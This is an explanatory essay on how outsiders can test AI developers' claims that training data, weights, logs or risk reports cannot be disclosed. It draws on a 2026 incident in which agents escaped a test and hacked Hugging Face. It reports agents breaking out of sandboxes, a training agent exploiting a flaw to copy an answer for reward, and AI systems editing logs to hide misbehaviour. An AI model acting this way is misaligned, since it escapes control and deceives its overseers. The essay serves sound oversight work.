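# Testing AI developers' claims that data, weights or logs cannot be disclosed

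## What does a developer claim when it says something cannot be disclosed?

Companies that build AI systems hold most of the evidence about whether those systems are safe. They know what a model learned from, control the computers it is kept on, and store the records of what it did. Regulators, courts, researchers and people harmed by accidents see mainly what the company releases. When one of them asks for more, the developer often responds with a non-disclosure claim, which is a statement that it cannot share the item, along with a reason, typically security, trade secrecy or users' privacy. A trade secret is information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect.

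Many claims that a file cannot be disclosed are true. For example, few people would want strangers' medical questions published online. But a company can make the same claim to hide an embarrassing file, and an outsider who has not seen the file has trouble telling which case it is. The outsider could believe the developer, or press for publication and accept whatever damage follows. Courts, medical archives and cryptographers have developed many procedures between these extremes, but all of them require a claim specific enough to check. Developers seldom make one when they refuse disclosure. Their safety assurances have a similar problem, according to Cotra (2026), who complained in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies do not put them in a form that an outsider could cleanly check.

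### What developers hold, and what it could show

An artifact is any item relevant to a model's safety: training data, weights, logs, reasoning traces, test results or an internal report. An accident in July 2026 involved nearly all of these. During an internal test at OpenAI, AI agents (models that act on their own through software tools) broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, responded by proposing outside investigations of such incidents. Its list of what investigators would need, reported in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, includes the models themselves, complete transcripts, interviews with staff and automated searches of the training data.

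Training data is the text, images and practice tasks from which a model learns. An investigator who can search it can look for the source of a model's bad behavior. OpenAI's own inquiry found such a source, which nobody could have found without the training records. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes an example in which an agent in training had the task of recreating a program. The agent exploited a vulnerability to reach the original, copied the answer and received a reward for doing so.

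Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy can run the model, so an investigator who has one can replay an incident with one circumstance changed and see whether the model would have gone further. Anyone with a copy can also alter the model, which is the main reason to guard weights closely.

Logs record what users asked, what a model answered or what an agent did. An investigator can learn from them what happened and how often, though the volume can be very large. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, Anthropic had to search that many transcripts to find four models that had reached the open internet during evaluations.

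A reasoning trace is the text a model writes to itself while it works on a task. It can help show what an agent was trying to do, which may not be clear from a list of its actions. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* (2026), a report on the Hugging Face incident by METR and a second research group, Redwood Research, describes an agent that came across the other agents' work, wrote that the activity was malicious and decided to avoid it. A list of actions alone would not distinguish that agent from one that had never noticed the activity.

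Internal risk reports show what a company believes and how sure it is. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had greatly sped up its research but had not doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic was less sure in the unpublished version, which METR read. In that version, the company put its central estimate just below a factor of two and added that an overall speed-up above two seemed plausible. Neither version is false, but a reader of the public one would be more confident than Anthropic was that the pace had not doubled.

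### The reasons developers give

User privacy applies most directly to training data that contains personal details and to logs, since people tell chatbots things they would not tell a neighbour. Trade secrecy can cover almost anything that would help a competitor. Concern about misuse applies to weights, because anyone who has them can remove the model's safeguards through further training. It also applies to any document that explains how to get around a defence.

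A developer that licensed its data from a publisher or bought it from a labelling firm may have a contract that forbids disclosure. Privacy statutes, court orders and the confidentiality of lawyers' advice can also prevent it. The last reason is the cost of finding the records, removing sensitive material and answering questions about the rest. Cost is sometimes a real obstacle, though it is easy to dismiss. METR estimated that it used about $400,000 worth of AI processing, at list prices, to analyse the records of the Hugging Face incident.

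Often a developer gives no reason. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) scores companies on what they reveal, and its *OpenAI Transparency Report* covers the models o3 and o4-mini. The first twenty questions concern training data. Fifteen of the entries read "Not disclosed" without explanation, and OpenAI earned a point on only one of the twenty. A company can earn some points without full disclosure. If it will not reveal what it pays for licensed data, it still earns the point by stating that a contract forbids it to. If it keeps outsiders away from narrow parts of its data, it may earn the point by justifying the restriction. CRFM is sensible to credit reasoned refusals but not silence, because outsiders cannot test a reason that the company has not given.

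In October 2026, Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* that it could not publicly share everything relevant to its safety work, because some of the information "could be useful to malicious actors" and some was commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information". It would therefore give outside evaluators deep access and have them report their evidence and conclusions. A team from METR would have access to Anthropic's systems and information close to that of an employee.

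This is a fairly good non-disclosure claim, but it joins a danger to the public and a danger to the company without saying which information falls under which. A reader might accept secrecy about a method of attack but object to secrecy about the amount of computing power behind a model. The reasons were no easier to separate once the arrangement produced a report. When METR assessed how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives Anthropic's explanation that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". A faster rival costs Anthropic money, but a faster race may also be dangerous for everyone, and Anthropic's chief executive had called on the industry to slow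 down only weeks before. The explanation fits both concerns, and an outsider cannot tell which of them led to any particular redaction.

### "We cannot publish this" and "we cannot show this to anyone"

Anthropic's statement contains the word "publicly", which narrows the claim. A developer that says "we cannot publish this" rules out giving everyone a copy to keep, whereas "we cannot show this to anyone" rules out every form of access for every recipient. Developers tend to have decent evidence that publication would cause harm, and they sometimes talk as if that evidence also ruled out all other access. It does not show that sharing the material with fewer people, or in a more limited form, would cause harm.

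Developers' own conduct often rules out the broader claim that a document is too dangerous to show to anyone. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) records that in March 2026 Anthropic gave METR an unredacted version of its report on the risk of sabotage by the model Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic did much the same with its internal risk report of August 2026. It kept the right to veto the resulting review and to redact any part of it, but *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) says it redacted nothing. In an earlier pilot, Anthropic showed METR an unredacted draft of an internal critique by its stress-testing team, while its answers to a checklist of key assumptions had to stay unpublished (METR, 2025).

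The closest thing to a real example of the broader claim concerns the model that did most of the hacking in July 2026. METR and Redwood Research could not question it because OpenAI had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted it from research access". OpenAI told the reviewers that its own researchers could not use it either. Even here, "cannot" meant that OpenAI had chosen to lock the model away. It may have had good security reasons, but whoever holds the key could presumably reverse the choice.

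### Four statements inside one refusal

A refusal to disclose becomes testable once it is split into the separate statements on which it depends:

1. The artifact exists and is what the developer says it is.
2. Disclosing it would cause a specific harm.
3. The harm would follow from disclosure to this recipient.
4. No narrower form of access would avoid the harm.

The statement that the material exists is worth checking, even if it seems obvious, because records have gaps and a company may hold only a summary of what people assume it holds in full. An October 2026 entry in METR's *Updates* also warns that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of their misbehaviour, so an agent involved in an incident may have been able to edit the log of it. If the material does not exist, there is no secret to protect, and the problem is the developer's record-keeping.

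For the harm to be specific, the developer has to say who would be hurt, by whom and by what route. "Commercially sensitive" does not yet do that. "A competitor could copy our method of filtering data from pages 12 to 15" does, and someone can then look at pages 12 to 15. (How often the feared harms come about is a question of evidence, and it differs from artifact to artifact.)

Most harms from disclosure depend on who receives the information. A competitor can exploit a trade secret, but a judge is in no position to do so and would break the law by passing it on.

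The claim that no narrower form of access would be safe is the hardest to establish, because a developer cannot prove it for every arrangement anyone might think of. Instead, the person asking can name one form of access, and the developer can say what harm would remain under it. If the developer cannot name any, it has not justified refusing that form of access, even if it has good reasons not to publish.

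A refusal needs all four statements, but none of them covers how much the artifact matters. Withheld information is material if it would change a reader's conclusion. A court might accept all four statements and still order disclosure because the evidence is indispensable. A refusal may also fail on all four even though nobody needed the document.

### From full publication to a yes or no

Anyone who wants to test the claim about narrower access needs to know what the alternatives are. They run roughly in this order, from the most revealing to the least:

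- Full publication: anyone may download the artifact and keep it.
- Redacted publication: anyone may read it, minus the passages the developer has removed.
- Confidential copy: a named recipient, such as a court or regulator, gets a copy and a duty to guard it.
- Supervised reading: a reviewer reads the artifact on the developer's premises and takes no copy away.
- Controlled interface: an outsider sends questions to a model or database that stays with the developer.
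- Submitted test: an outsider writes a program, and the developer runs it on the artifact and returns the result.
- Secure enclave: agreed code runs in a protected area of a chip, on data the machine's operator cannot read.
- Aggregate figures: the developer releases counts or rates and no individual records.
- Reviewer's verdict: the public gets the conclusions of a trusted outsider who has seen more.
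- Yes-or-no answer: the asker learns whether one statement is true and nothing else.

The order is only rough, because someone who can send ten thousand queries through an interface may learn more than someone who spends an afternoon in a reading room.

Much of the vocabulary for the middle of this list comes from two papers. The older, *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020), describes a system as having structured transparency to the extent that it enforces rules, fixed in advance, about who may know what, when they may know it and what they may do with the knowledge. Its stock example is a bomb-sniffing dog, whose handler learns that a bag is safe but not what is in it.

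Trask and colleagues trace the usual difficulties with sharing information to three problems. The copy problem is that whoever shares information loses control over its use. The bundling problem is that one fact is hard to share or verify without revealing others. For example, a driver's licence proves its owner's age only if the whole card is shown, including the address. Having a third party inspect the information on everyone's behalf raises the recursive oversight problem, because someone must then oversee the third party.

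They then list five properties that a good arrangement may need. For example, an outsider may want to run a search over a developer's logs. Input privacy means that the search can run without the outsider reading the logs. Output privacy means that nobody can infer the underlying records from the answer. Input verification means that the outsider can confirm that the logs are the real ones, and output verification means that the outsider can confirm that the agreed search is the one that ran. Flow governance means that neither side can quietly change the rules. The privacy properties mostly protect the developer, so an arrangement also needs the verification properties to protect whoever asked for the search.

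Trask and colleagues also expect that, as the technical tools mature, a service's insistence that it needs a copy of people's data will lose legitimacy. The same reasoning weakens a developer's claim that outsiders could learn nothing without a copy of *its* data. In 2020 the argument depended partly on tools yet to be built, because the field still lacked general-purpose software for most of what it required.

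Structured access, the other idea, concerns what people can do with a model more than what they know about it. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) defines it as a controlled, arm's-length interaction between an AI system and its user. The argument starts from the fact that a model is both a file and a tool, so a developer can let people use the tool without giving them the file. Shevlane's early example is OpenAI's GPT-3, which approved customers used over the internet while the company kept the weights.

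Shevlane argues against relying on partial disclosure because it works for facts but not for know-how. A hospital can release one fact from a record and withhold the rest, but no part of a weapon's blueprint or a model's code gives the recipient enough knowledge for the good uses without also giving enough for the bad ones. Microsoft researchers tried to find such a midpoint with their chatbot DialoGPT. They worried that it would produce offensive text, so they released the model without the last piece of code needed to generate any text. Users could do nothing with the model until they found a substitute for that code online, which then gave them full use of it.

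He wrote mainly about releasing products safely, but he saw that the approach could also serve research. An outsider could upload a tool for examining a model's inner workings, and the developer would run it and send back the results. He left open how deep such an examination could go before it revealed how to rebuild the model. He acknowledged that this arrangement puts the developer in charge of who sees what, but replied that governments or independent bodies could set the terms and require some minimum access for outside researchers. That is a fair reply where such rules exist, but without them the developer controls both the model and outsiders' means of examining it.

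### A worked example: the incident log

Suppose a developer's AI agent gets onto the internet during an internal test and breaks into another company's servers. A journalist, the victim, a state attorney general and an outside reviewer each ask for the logs. The developer refuses them all, saying the logs contain private data and would help attackers.

Whether the logs are complete depends on when recording began and whether anyone, including the agent, altered them. In the Hugging Face incident, at least a week passed between the first problematic behaviour and OpenAI's discovery that its own models were responsible, so a log that began with the discovery would have missed the event. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to look only at the period from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), so they could not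 vouch for the record outside those dates.

The alleged harm from disclosing the log depends on the type of content. Stolen passwords are dangerous until their owners change them. A software flaw that the agent discovered is dangerous until the supplier fixes it, and because it is know-how in Shevlane's sense, removing a few words from the description will not make it safe. Files copied from the victim stay private indefinitely. The agent's reasoning traces are commercially sensitive because a competitor could train a model on them. Since this was an internal test, the log probably contains no conversations with customers, although the phrase "private data" suggests them. The developer therefore has several reasons for withholding particular passages, some of them only for a few weeks, rather than one reason for withholding the whole log.

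The answer also depends on who would receive the material. All of these harms count when the recipient is the journalist, who would publish it. The victim, Hugging Face, already knows its own files and may have reconstructed much of the attack. It counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days in its forensic analysis. The developer can hardly cite the victim's privacy as a reason to withhold the traces from the victim, though it might still claim they are trade secrets. An attorney general can demand documents and is answerable for what happens to them. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena over the incident in August 2026. The reviewer can sign a confidentiality agreement.

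That leaves narrower forms of access, and OpenAI used several in the real case. It published its own 37-page account, *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. It also let three researchers work on its premises for a total of six days and publish 91 pages of findings, after redactions. The visit was planned for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice when the data proved too limited. In METR's summary, which beSpacific (2026) reposted, the researchers stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing else important to their conclusions except where they said so. Their remit did not include confirming OpenAI's own account, and METR (2026) notes that they did not see it before publication. Supervised reading was clearly possible, so a developer in the same position that refused it would need a reason beyond those it gave the journalist.

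If the developer in the example refuses even that, the reviewer can still ask whether any agent tried to reach the internet before the date on which the published account begins. A yes or no would reveal no password, software flaw or line of reasoning, so neither of the developer's stated reasons would justify refusing to answer. But the reviewer would have to take the developer's word for the answer unless somebody else has read the log or can check how the developer arrived at that answer.

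## When are the dangers of sharing real?

The evidence that disclosure would cause harm is much stronger for some artifacts than for others. A company with good reason to keep its chat logs private may have only a weak case for withholding its training data. The case for withholding logs rests on twenty years of experiments, most of which found that deleting names protects people less than one would expect.

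### Logs: deleting the names is not enough

In 2006 AOL, then a large internet provider, published about 20 million search queries from some 650,000 customers for researchers to use. It had replaced each customer's name with a number. Reporters at the *New York Times* traced the queries filed under one number to a 62-year-old widow in Georgia, who had looked up people with her surname and services in her town. That year Netflix also released anonymous subscribers' film ratings for a programming contest. Two computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov, showed that a handful of ratings was enough to match a subscriber to a public profile on the film website IMDb.

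Those attacks required either a patient human reader or data in rows and columns, but language models can now do the reading. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) selected 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn pages. They removed the links and other direct identifiers, then gave an AI agent with web search a summary of what each person had posted. The agent correctly named 226 of them, or 67%, and 90% of the names it offered were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. The researchers acknowledge that people who link to their LinkedIn pages are easier to find than people who are trying to hide, so the success rate for ordinary users is probably lower.

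People who had reason to think they were anonymous have also been identified. Anthropic published 1,250 interviews with professionals about their use of AI, after removing identifying details. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, tried 24 of the interviews with scientists and identified six people. Lermen and colleagues tried 33 and identified nine, though they had to judge the matches by hand. When Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, extended the search to all 1,250 interviews, they verified matches for 43 people, or 3.4%. This rate is much lower because scientists who describe their published work are unusually easy to look up.

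Nobody outside Anthropic has the true names, so Wen and Li could not tell how many people they had missed. They therefore wrote 822 artificial interviews based on real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit, and tested fifteen model set-ups on these interviews. The best five named the right person about 48% of the time. Two of those five used models that anyone can download, so no company could stop the attack by closing an account. When the six strongest set-ups with web search expressed high confidence, they were right at least 89% of the time, so an attacker could use the confidence ratings to decide which names to trust.

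The defences did poorly. Wen and Li masked every name, including those of places and organisations, in a sample of interviews whose speakers the models had been able to identify. At least one model still identified the speaker in 85% of them. Replacing the telling details with plausible false ones halved the average accuracy, but logs altered in this way would be of little use to a safety investigator.

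A developer that refuses to publish its users' conversations, even without names, therefore has a strong case. OpenAI cited users' privacy when newspapers demanded ChatGPT logs in court. The experiments provide less evidence about the risk of showing the same conversations to a reviewer who has promised not to look anyone up. Kimi K3, one of the downloadable models, gave a confident answer for 39% of the artificial interviews when it could search the web and for 12% when it could not. A reading room without an internet connection would lower the risk considerably, though some people could still be identified from what a model learned in training.

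### Weights: nobody can recall a copy

In February 2023 Meta gave its model LLaMA to approved outside researchers. The whole model, including its weights, then appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. This is the clearest case of an artifact becoming public after a developer shared it with a limited group. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), written for the British defence think tank RUSI, uses it as an example of accidental exposure.

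Meta could not undo the leak because there was no central copy to delete and the file could run without a connection to Meta. A developer cannot update leaked weights or see what people do with them.

Most safeguards are lost once someone has a private copy of a model. A company that runs a model on its own computers can screen requests, watch for suspicious patterns and ban accounts, but it can't do this when someone else runs a copy. The remaining safeguard is the model's training to refuse dangerous requests. Hurel and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Lermen (who also led the Hacker News study) and others, which found that a little further training undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a later Meta model with public weights. They also describe WormGPT, a tool for criminals that appeared in 2023. Its maker claimed to have built it by training an openly available model on material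 about malware.

This evidence is old for this field. The models were far weaker than those of 2026, and the WormGPT story relies partly on a criminal's advertising. Developers may since have made refusals harder to remove. But anyone who holds the weights can keep trying in private, without a time limit, so a safeguard would have to withstand every attempt by every holder. It therefore seems reasonable to believe a developer that says its most capable model would lose its protections after a leak.

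The risk of a leak justifies great caution about handing over copies of a model, but not a refusal to let anyone examine it, because a reviewer who works on the developer's computers has no copy that could leak. After Meta's LLaMA model leaked, two US senators complained that Meta had distributed it without restricting access, so even that leak is partly an argument for better forms of access.

### Training data: three different worries

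A training set contains books, articles, code and pictures that belong to other people. Even if the law allows a developer to train on a work, the developer may have no right to distribute copies, and publication could hurt the authors as well as the developer. This is a good reason not to publish the data, but a much weaker reason to stop an investigator from searching it, since the investigator does not need to take copies away.

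Training sets also contain personal data. In 2020 the security researcher Nicholas Carlini and others got GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to reproduce passages from its training text, some containing names, telephone numbers and email addresses. So developers are right that the data is sensitive. But the experiment also weakens the claim that secrecy protects the people in the data, because the researchers extracted some of their details from the model while the data itself was private.

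The evidence is weakest for hazardous content, such as text that would help someone build a weapon. Hurel and colleagues rate the risk that training data would help someone cause real-world harm as medium. They give a high rating to the risk that a competitor or a foreign state would use it to rebuild a model's abilities, because the data and the methods for preparing it amount to a blueprint. These ratings are experts' judgements, and there are few public incidents to check them against. Much of the hazardous text in a set collected from the web is presumably still online, so the added danger would come mainly from material that the developer bought or commissioned, and from having scattered documents together in one place.

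Business Insider reported a small leak in July 2025, when a contractor had left open a folder with guidance on which websites to use in refining Anthropic's models. It found no sign that anyone had misused the contents, though this hardly proves that such leaks are harmless. The case does show that outside companies already handle this sort of information, so a developer that says no outsider can be trusted with it has to explain why its contractors can.

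### Reasoning traces: rivals do want them

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. Rivals can do it without permission, and they particularly want reasoning traces, which contain the steps towards an answer as well as the answer. Companies therefore usually hide the full reasoning from users, according to the *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

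There is a lot of evidence that rivals have tried to copy AI models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with the company's model, Claude. It says Moonshot later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. Just Security reports that OpenAI and Google disclosed similar activity in the same month. In September, the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) jointly warned about copying by Chinese developers. Their warning names six companies and lists the extraction of reasoning among their tactics.

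OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, from the same month, describes an operation that had targeted hidden reasoning since July. The operators manipulated the model into revealing its reasoning through the product OpenAI sells to the public, rather than breaking into a database.

How much a rival gains from exact traces is less certain. Anthropic trained one copy of one of its models on full traces and another on summaries. The first scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and the second scored 71.8%, according to 许's *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November, reports that models also learned more from exact traces than from summaries in tests on programming and defensive security.

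Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, dispute the value of hiding the traces. They point out that a rival can follow copying with reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. After that step, data easily obtained from existing commercial services had improved the copies' reasoning as much as full hidden traces would have. OpenAI's copies also went through a light round of reinforcement learning, and those trained on exact traces still did better. Whether hiding the traces helps may therefore depend on how much further training the rival can afford, and the companies in the government warning can probably afford a good deal.

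The developers' worry about copying seems sincere, at least. Anthropic said it had turned away paying traffic worth meaningful revenue to stop it. It also cited safety in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), saying that companies have released copied models without comparably strong safeguards. By its early estimate, new defences had cut the data copiers collected by 90 to 99%. OpenAI reported that attempts to extract earlier reasoning succeeded 54% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra.

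Secrecy also carries safety risks. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, objects that people who run AI agents need reasoning traces, which often show the first sign that an agent is going wrong. Without them, a faulty process may run longer before anyone stops it.

Copying a model also takes many exchanges. The smallest of the three campaigns that Anthropic described in February involved more than 150,000. A rival would learn very little from a few dozen traces quoted in an accident report, although they might reveal a particular trick or an unreleased ability. The evidence supports hiding traces from ordinary customers, and perhaps refusing to publish them in bulk, but it gives a developer little reason to withhold them from an investigator who is not building a model.

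### Could the reviewer leak?

A developer may accept that an investigator is honest and still worry that someone will steal the shared material from the investigator. Hurel and colleagues tried to map this risk. Between October and December 2025 they held three workshops with evaluators, security specialists and AI companies, and consulted 39 experts in all. Google supported the project.

The framework distinguishes three levels of access. An evaluator with black-box access can only question a model and read its answers. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the internals, and sometimes permission to train the model further. With white-box access, the evaluator sees everything, including the weights, the training data and the internal documents. The framework also rates how much different forms of access contribute to particular dangers. Permission to question a model poses a medium risk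 of theft, because the answers can be used for distillation. Permission to read the weights poses a high risk of theft. Permission to change the model's internals is the most dangerous overall, because an intruder could use it to remove safeguards or plant hidden behaviour.

The authors call the ratings indicative and concede that some of the threats are hypothetical. Apart from the LLaMA leak, most of their real examples did not involve evaluators. That is only mildly reassuring, because outside evaluation is young and companies disclose few incidents. The authors still conclude that the risks call for protections suited to each case and "not a blanket restriction". That conclusion carries some weight because a developer backed the project.

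Their list of remedies includes passwords that expire automatically, computing environments from which nobody can export files, and secure enclaves, which have weaknesses of their own. Under the framework, the developer is responsible for every technical measure on the list, and the two sides share responsibility for most of the procedural and contractual ones. A developer that refuses to share because of leaks, but has put none of these measures in place, is citing a risk it could reduce itself.

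In February 2026 the evaluator METR described six levels of confidentiality, from public information to matters that only a few named staff may know. It gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", which staff use even when everyone in the conversation knows which model is meant. Only the researchers assigned to a model can see what it writes. New employees practise deflecting awkward questions in mock interviews. METR's list of likely slips includes revealing the names of meetings, which appear on screens outside conference rooms, and betting in public prediction markets on subjects where METR has inside knowledge.

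These precautions did not prevent two near-misses that spring. In March an attacker stole a key from a researcher's personal server, where a fault had silently switched off the login check. The key gave access only to models that were already public. METR (2026) disclosed in August that the attacker had used it to consume about $600,000 worth of AI processing over three weeks. Nobody noticed sooner because METR's normal usage is so high, and because the developer had donated the credits, so there was no bill.

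The second episode came closer to exposing developers' secrets. In May, while attackers were probing METR's systems, a faulty tool on its public website left unpublished data accessible. The database behind the tool should have held only results from non-sensitive models, but someone had included sensitive material by mistake. An independent security researcher found the flaw and reported it. METR found no sign in its records that the attackers had discovered the flaw, and it believes they took nothing confidential.

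METR sorts its data into four categories by sensitivity. The third includes hidden reasoning traces and the outputs of unreleased models, and the fourth includes details of how developers train their models. Some material from the third category was accessible in May. As far as METR knows, nobody took any, and nothing from the fourth was exposed. An outside security firm helped investigate. METR has since hired a head of security and separated its public website from its internal systems.

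A sceptical developer could fairly argue that two near-misses in three months at one of the field's most experienced reviewers make a real leak likely sooner or later. Medical data services have also had breaches. But artifacts are not perfectly safe at the developer either. In 2025 US prosecutors charged a former Google employee with stealing secrets about the systems on which Google trains its models. The danger of sharing is the risk that the reviewer adds to this existing risk, and it cannot be calculated from public figures. The added risk is surely larger when the reviewer takes away a copy than when it works on the developer's premises.

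### Harms that depend on the recipient

Most of these harms depend on who receives the material. Reasoning traces help a company that is training a competing model, anonymous logs endanger users when somebody tries to identify them, and a hazardous document is dangerous when its reader wants to use it. These risks don't justify refusing a regulator or an organisation like METR unless the developer can explain why that recipient would cause the harm.

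A few harms can occur no matter who receives the material. Even an honest and careful organisation can have a file stolen. Better security reduces this risk but cannot eliminate it, and a theft of weights could not be undone. A person who told a chatbot about an illness loses some privacy when a stranger reads the conversation, even if the stranger never learns the person's name. A developer that promised not to show a supplier's data to anyone breaks that promise by showing it to a discreet reviewer, although the developer agreed to those terms and could ask for an exception in its next contract.

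The only harms that could justify refusing everyone arise mainly when someone receives a copy or reads the contents. They give a developer good reason to refuse all outsiders a copy of its weights, and some reason to keep people from reading private conversations. They hardly apply if the developer runs an outsider's search on its own machines and returns a single number, such as how many of a million conversations contained a request for help with a cyberattack. The developer would need a different reason to refuse that kind of search.

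## How do courts and agencies test a claim of confidentiality?

Judges often have to decide whether a document must be disclosed when only the side withholding it has read it. That side says disclosure would cause harm, and the other side can hardly argue without knowing what the document contains. American courts developed many of their methods for testing such claims in suits under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which entitles anyone to a federal agency's records unless one of nine exemptions applies. Courts and regulators use similar methods to test companies' claims of confidentiality, and a federal court in New York has applied several of them to OpenAI.

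### A list of what is missing

In the early 1970s Robert Vaughn, a law professor, asked to see a federal commission's evaluations of how other agencies managed their staff. The commission refused. Its evidence was a sworn statement in which an official gave his opinion that the documents were exempt, and the trial court accepted it. On appeal, Wilkey (1973), in *Robert G. Vaughn, Appellant, v. Bernard Rosen*, objected that Vaughn could not contest a description this vague, which left the judge to search the documents without an opponent's help. The appeals court sent the case back and told the government to itemise. Lawyers call the result a Vaughn index, and it works as follows:

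1. The agency lists every document, or part of a document, that it has withheld.
2. For each entry, it names the exemption it relies on and explains why the exemption covers that material.
3. The requester, who still has not seen the documents, challenges the entries that look weak.
4. The judge rules on them, and may first demand a fuller explanation or read the material.

According to FOIA Wiki's *Vaughn Indices*, a Vaughn index is meant to let a judge reach a rational decision without viewing the documents, and to make the dispute between the parties less one-sided. The agency prepares the index because Congress gave it the burden of justifying secrecy, as the D.C. Circuit explained in *Ellen L. Ray and William H. Schaap v. Stansfield Turner*.

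Agencies can defeat the purpose of an index by filling it with stock phrases. In *Founding Church of Scientology of Washington, D. C., Inc. v. Bell*, the D.C. Circuit agreed with the church that the government had not explained its withholding in enough detail. The court required an index to state specifically which exemption supports each decision to withhold.

For the log of an AI agent's break-in, a useful entry might read "lines 400 to 460, description of a flaw in a supplier's software, withheld until the supplier repairs it". An attacker learns almost nothing from this, but a reader can ask the supplier whether it has repaired the flaw. The reader would not know to ask that if the entry read only "security-sensitive material".

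FOIA does not bind private companies, so a developer does not have to give a journalist a Vaughn index. In a lawsuit, however, a company that withholds documents as confidential communications with its lawyers normally has to itemise them for its opponent in a similar list, called a privilege log.

### Private reading by a judge or a special master

A judge who doubts an index can read the documents without showing them to the requester. Lawyers call this in camera inspection. Congress wrote the power expressly into FOIA in 1974. The Justice Department advised agencies at the time that the power applied to records withheld under any exemption, including the one for national defence.

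A judge who reads the disputed pages privately can catch a false description that an index would not reveal, such as a page labelled "user data" that contains no user data. But a judge who reads alone hears only the holder's account of what the pages mean. Deciding whether three pages on filtering training data would help a competitor is much harder, and few judges have the technical background to try. No judge could read millions of chatbot conversations in chambers either.

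A court can appoint a special master, an outsider who helps the judge test the claim. Judge Wilkey suggested this in the Vaughn case for large collections of documents. In 1988 the same appeals court let a trial judge use a master to help with a large number of classified papers about the failed attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran. A master can be an engineer, which makes the procedure useful for disputes about AI. In ordinary civil cases the parties usually pay the master's fees, which are a smaller burden for a large developer than for a small opponent.

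### Protective orders

A protective order lets the opposing party see the material under restrictions. The order specifies who may read the material and forbids them to use it outside the case. Anyone who violates the order risks punishment for contempt of court. In disputes between software companies, the most sensitive files often go only to outside lawyers and experts, so the competitor's own engineers never see them. Source code commonly stays in a locked room, on a computer without an internet connection.

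OpenAI provided access to its training data in a room of this kind. News Plaintiffs (2026), the *New York Times* and other publishers suing OpenAI over copyright, describe the arrangement in a request for sanctions. In September 2024 OpenAI told the court that it had no tools to search the data efficiently and proposed that the publishers' experts search it themselves, on laptops it would supply, in a single room in San Francisco. The publishers counted nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week. They say OpenAI refused to install some of their software and shut down searches in progress. That November they told the court that OpenAI's engineers had erased all their programs and search results from one of the machines.

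This is one party's account, but the company that controls the inspection room can clearly slow the inspectors down, through malice or clumsiness. OpenAI can hardly claim that no outsider may search the data when it has let in the opposing side's experts.

Companies do not always trust a protective order to keep their secrets. In March 2026 the chemical maker Arkema sued the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to stop it from handing over Arkema's confidential filings in someone else's lawsuit. According to Mondaq, Arkema argued that the disclosure was too broad and the order's terms too weak. Because the objection concerns particular terms, a judge can respond by tightening them.

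### Must the company show that disclosure would hurt?

For decades, an American company that wanted to keep its information out of a FOIA release generally had to show that disclosure would probably cause "substantial competitive harm". The Supreme Court ended that requirement in 2019. The *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked for the amounts that individual grocery stores took in from food stamps, and a grocers' trade association fought the release. Under the new standard, quoted in the Justice Department's *Food Mktg. Inst. v. Argus Leader Media*, commercial information is confidential at least where its owner "customarily and actually" treats it as private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. SCOTUSblog's *Court gives broad meaning to “confidential” in FOIA exemption* notes that the six-justice majority overruled a decision that rested on longstanding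 precedent.

Under the new standard, a company can establish that its information is confidential largely by having kept it secret. A developer that gives a federal agency an internal risk report, with a promise of privacy, can therefore expect the agency to resist a journalist's request for it. Harm is still partly relevant, because since 2016 FOIA has allowed agencies to withhold information only if they reasonably foresee that disclosure would harm an interest that an exemption protects. In 2022 a federal appeals court in New York took this to mean harm to the company's commercial or financial interests. *Argus Leader* concerns what the public can get from an agency, and does not limit what a judge can order a company to give its opponent in a lawsuit.

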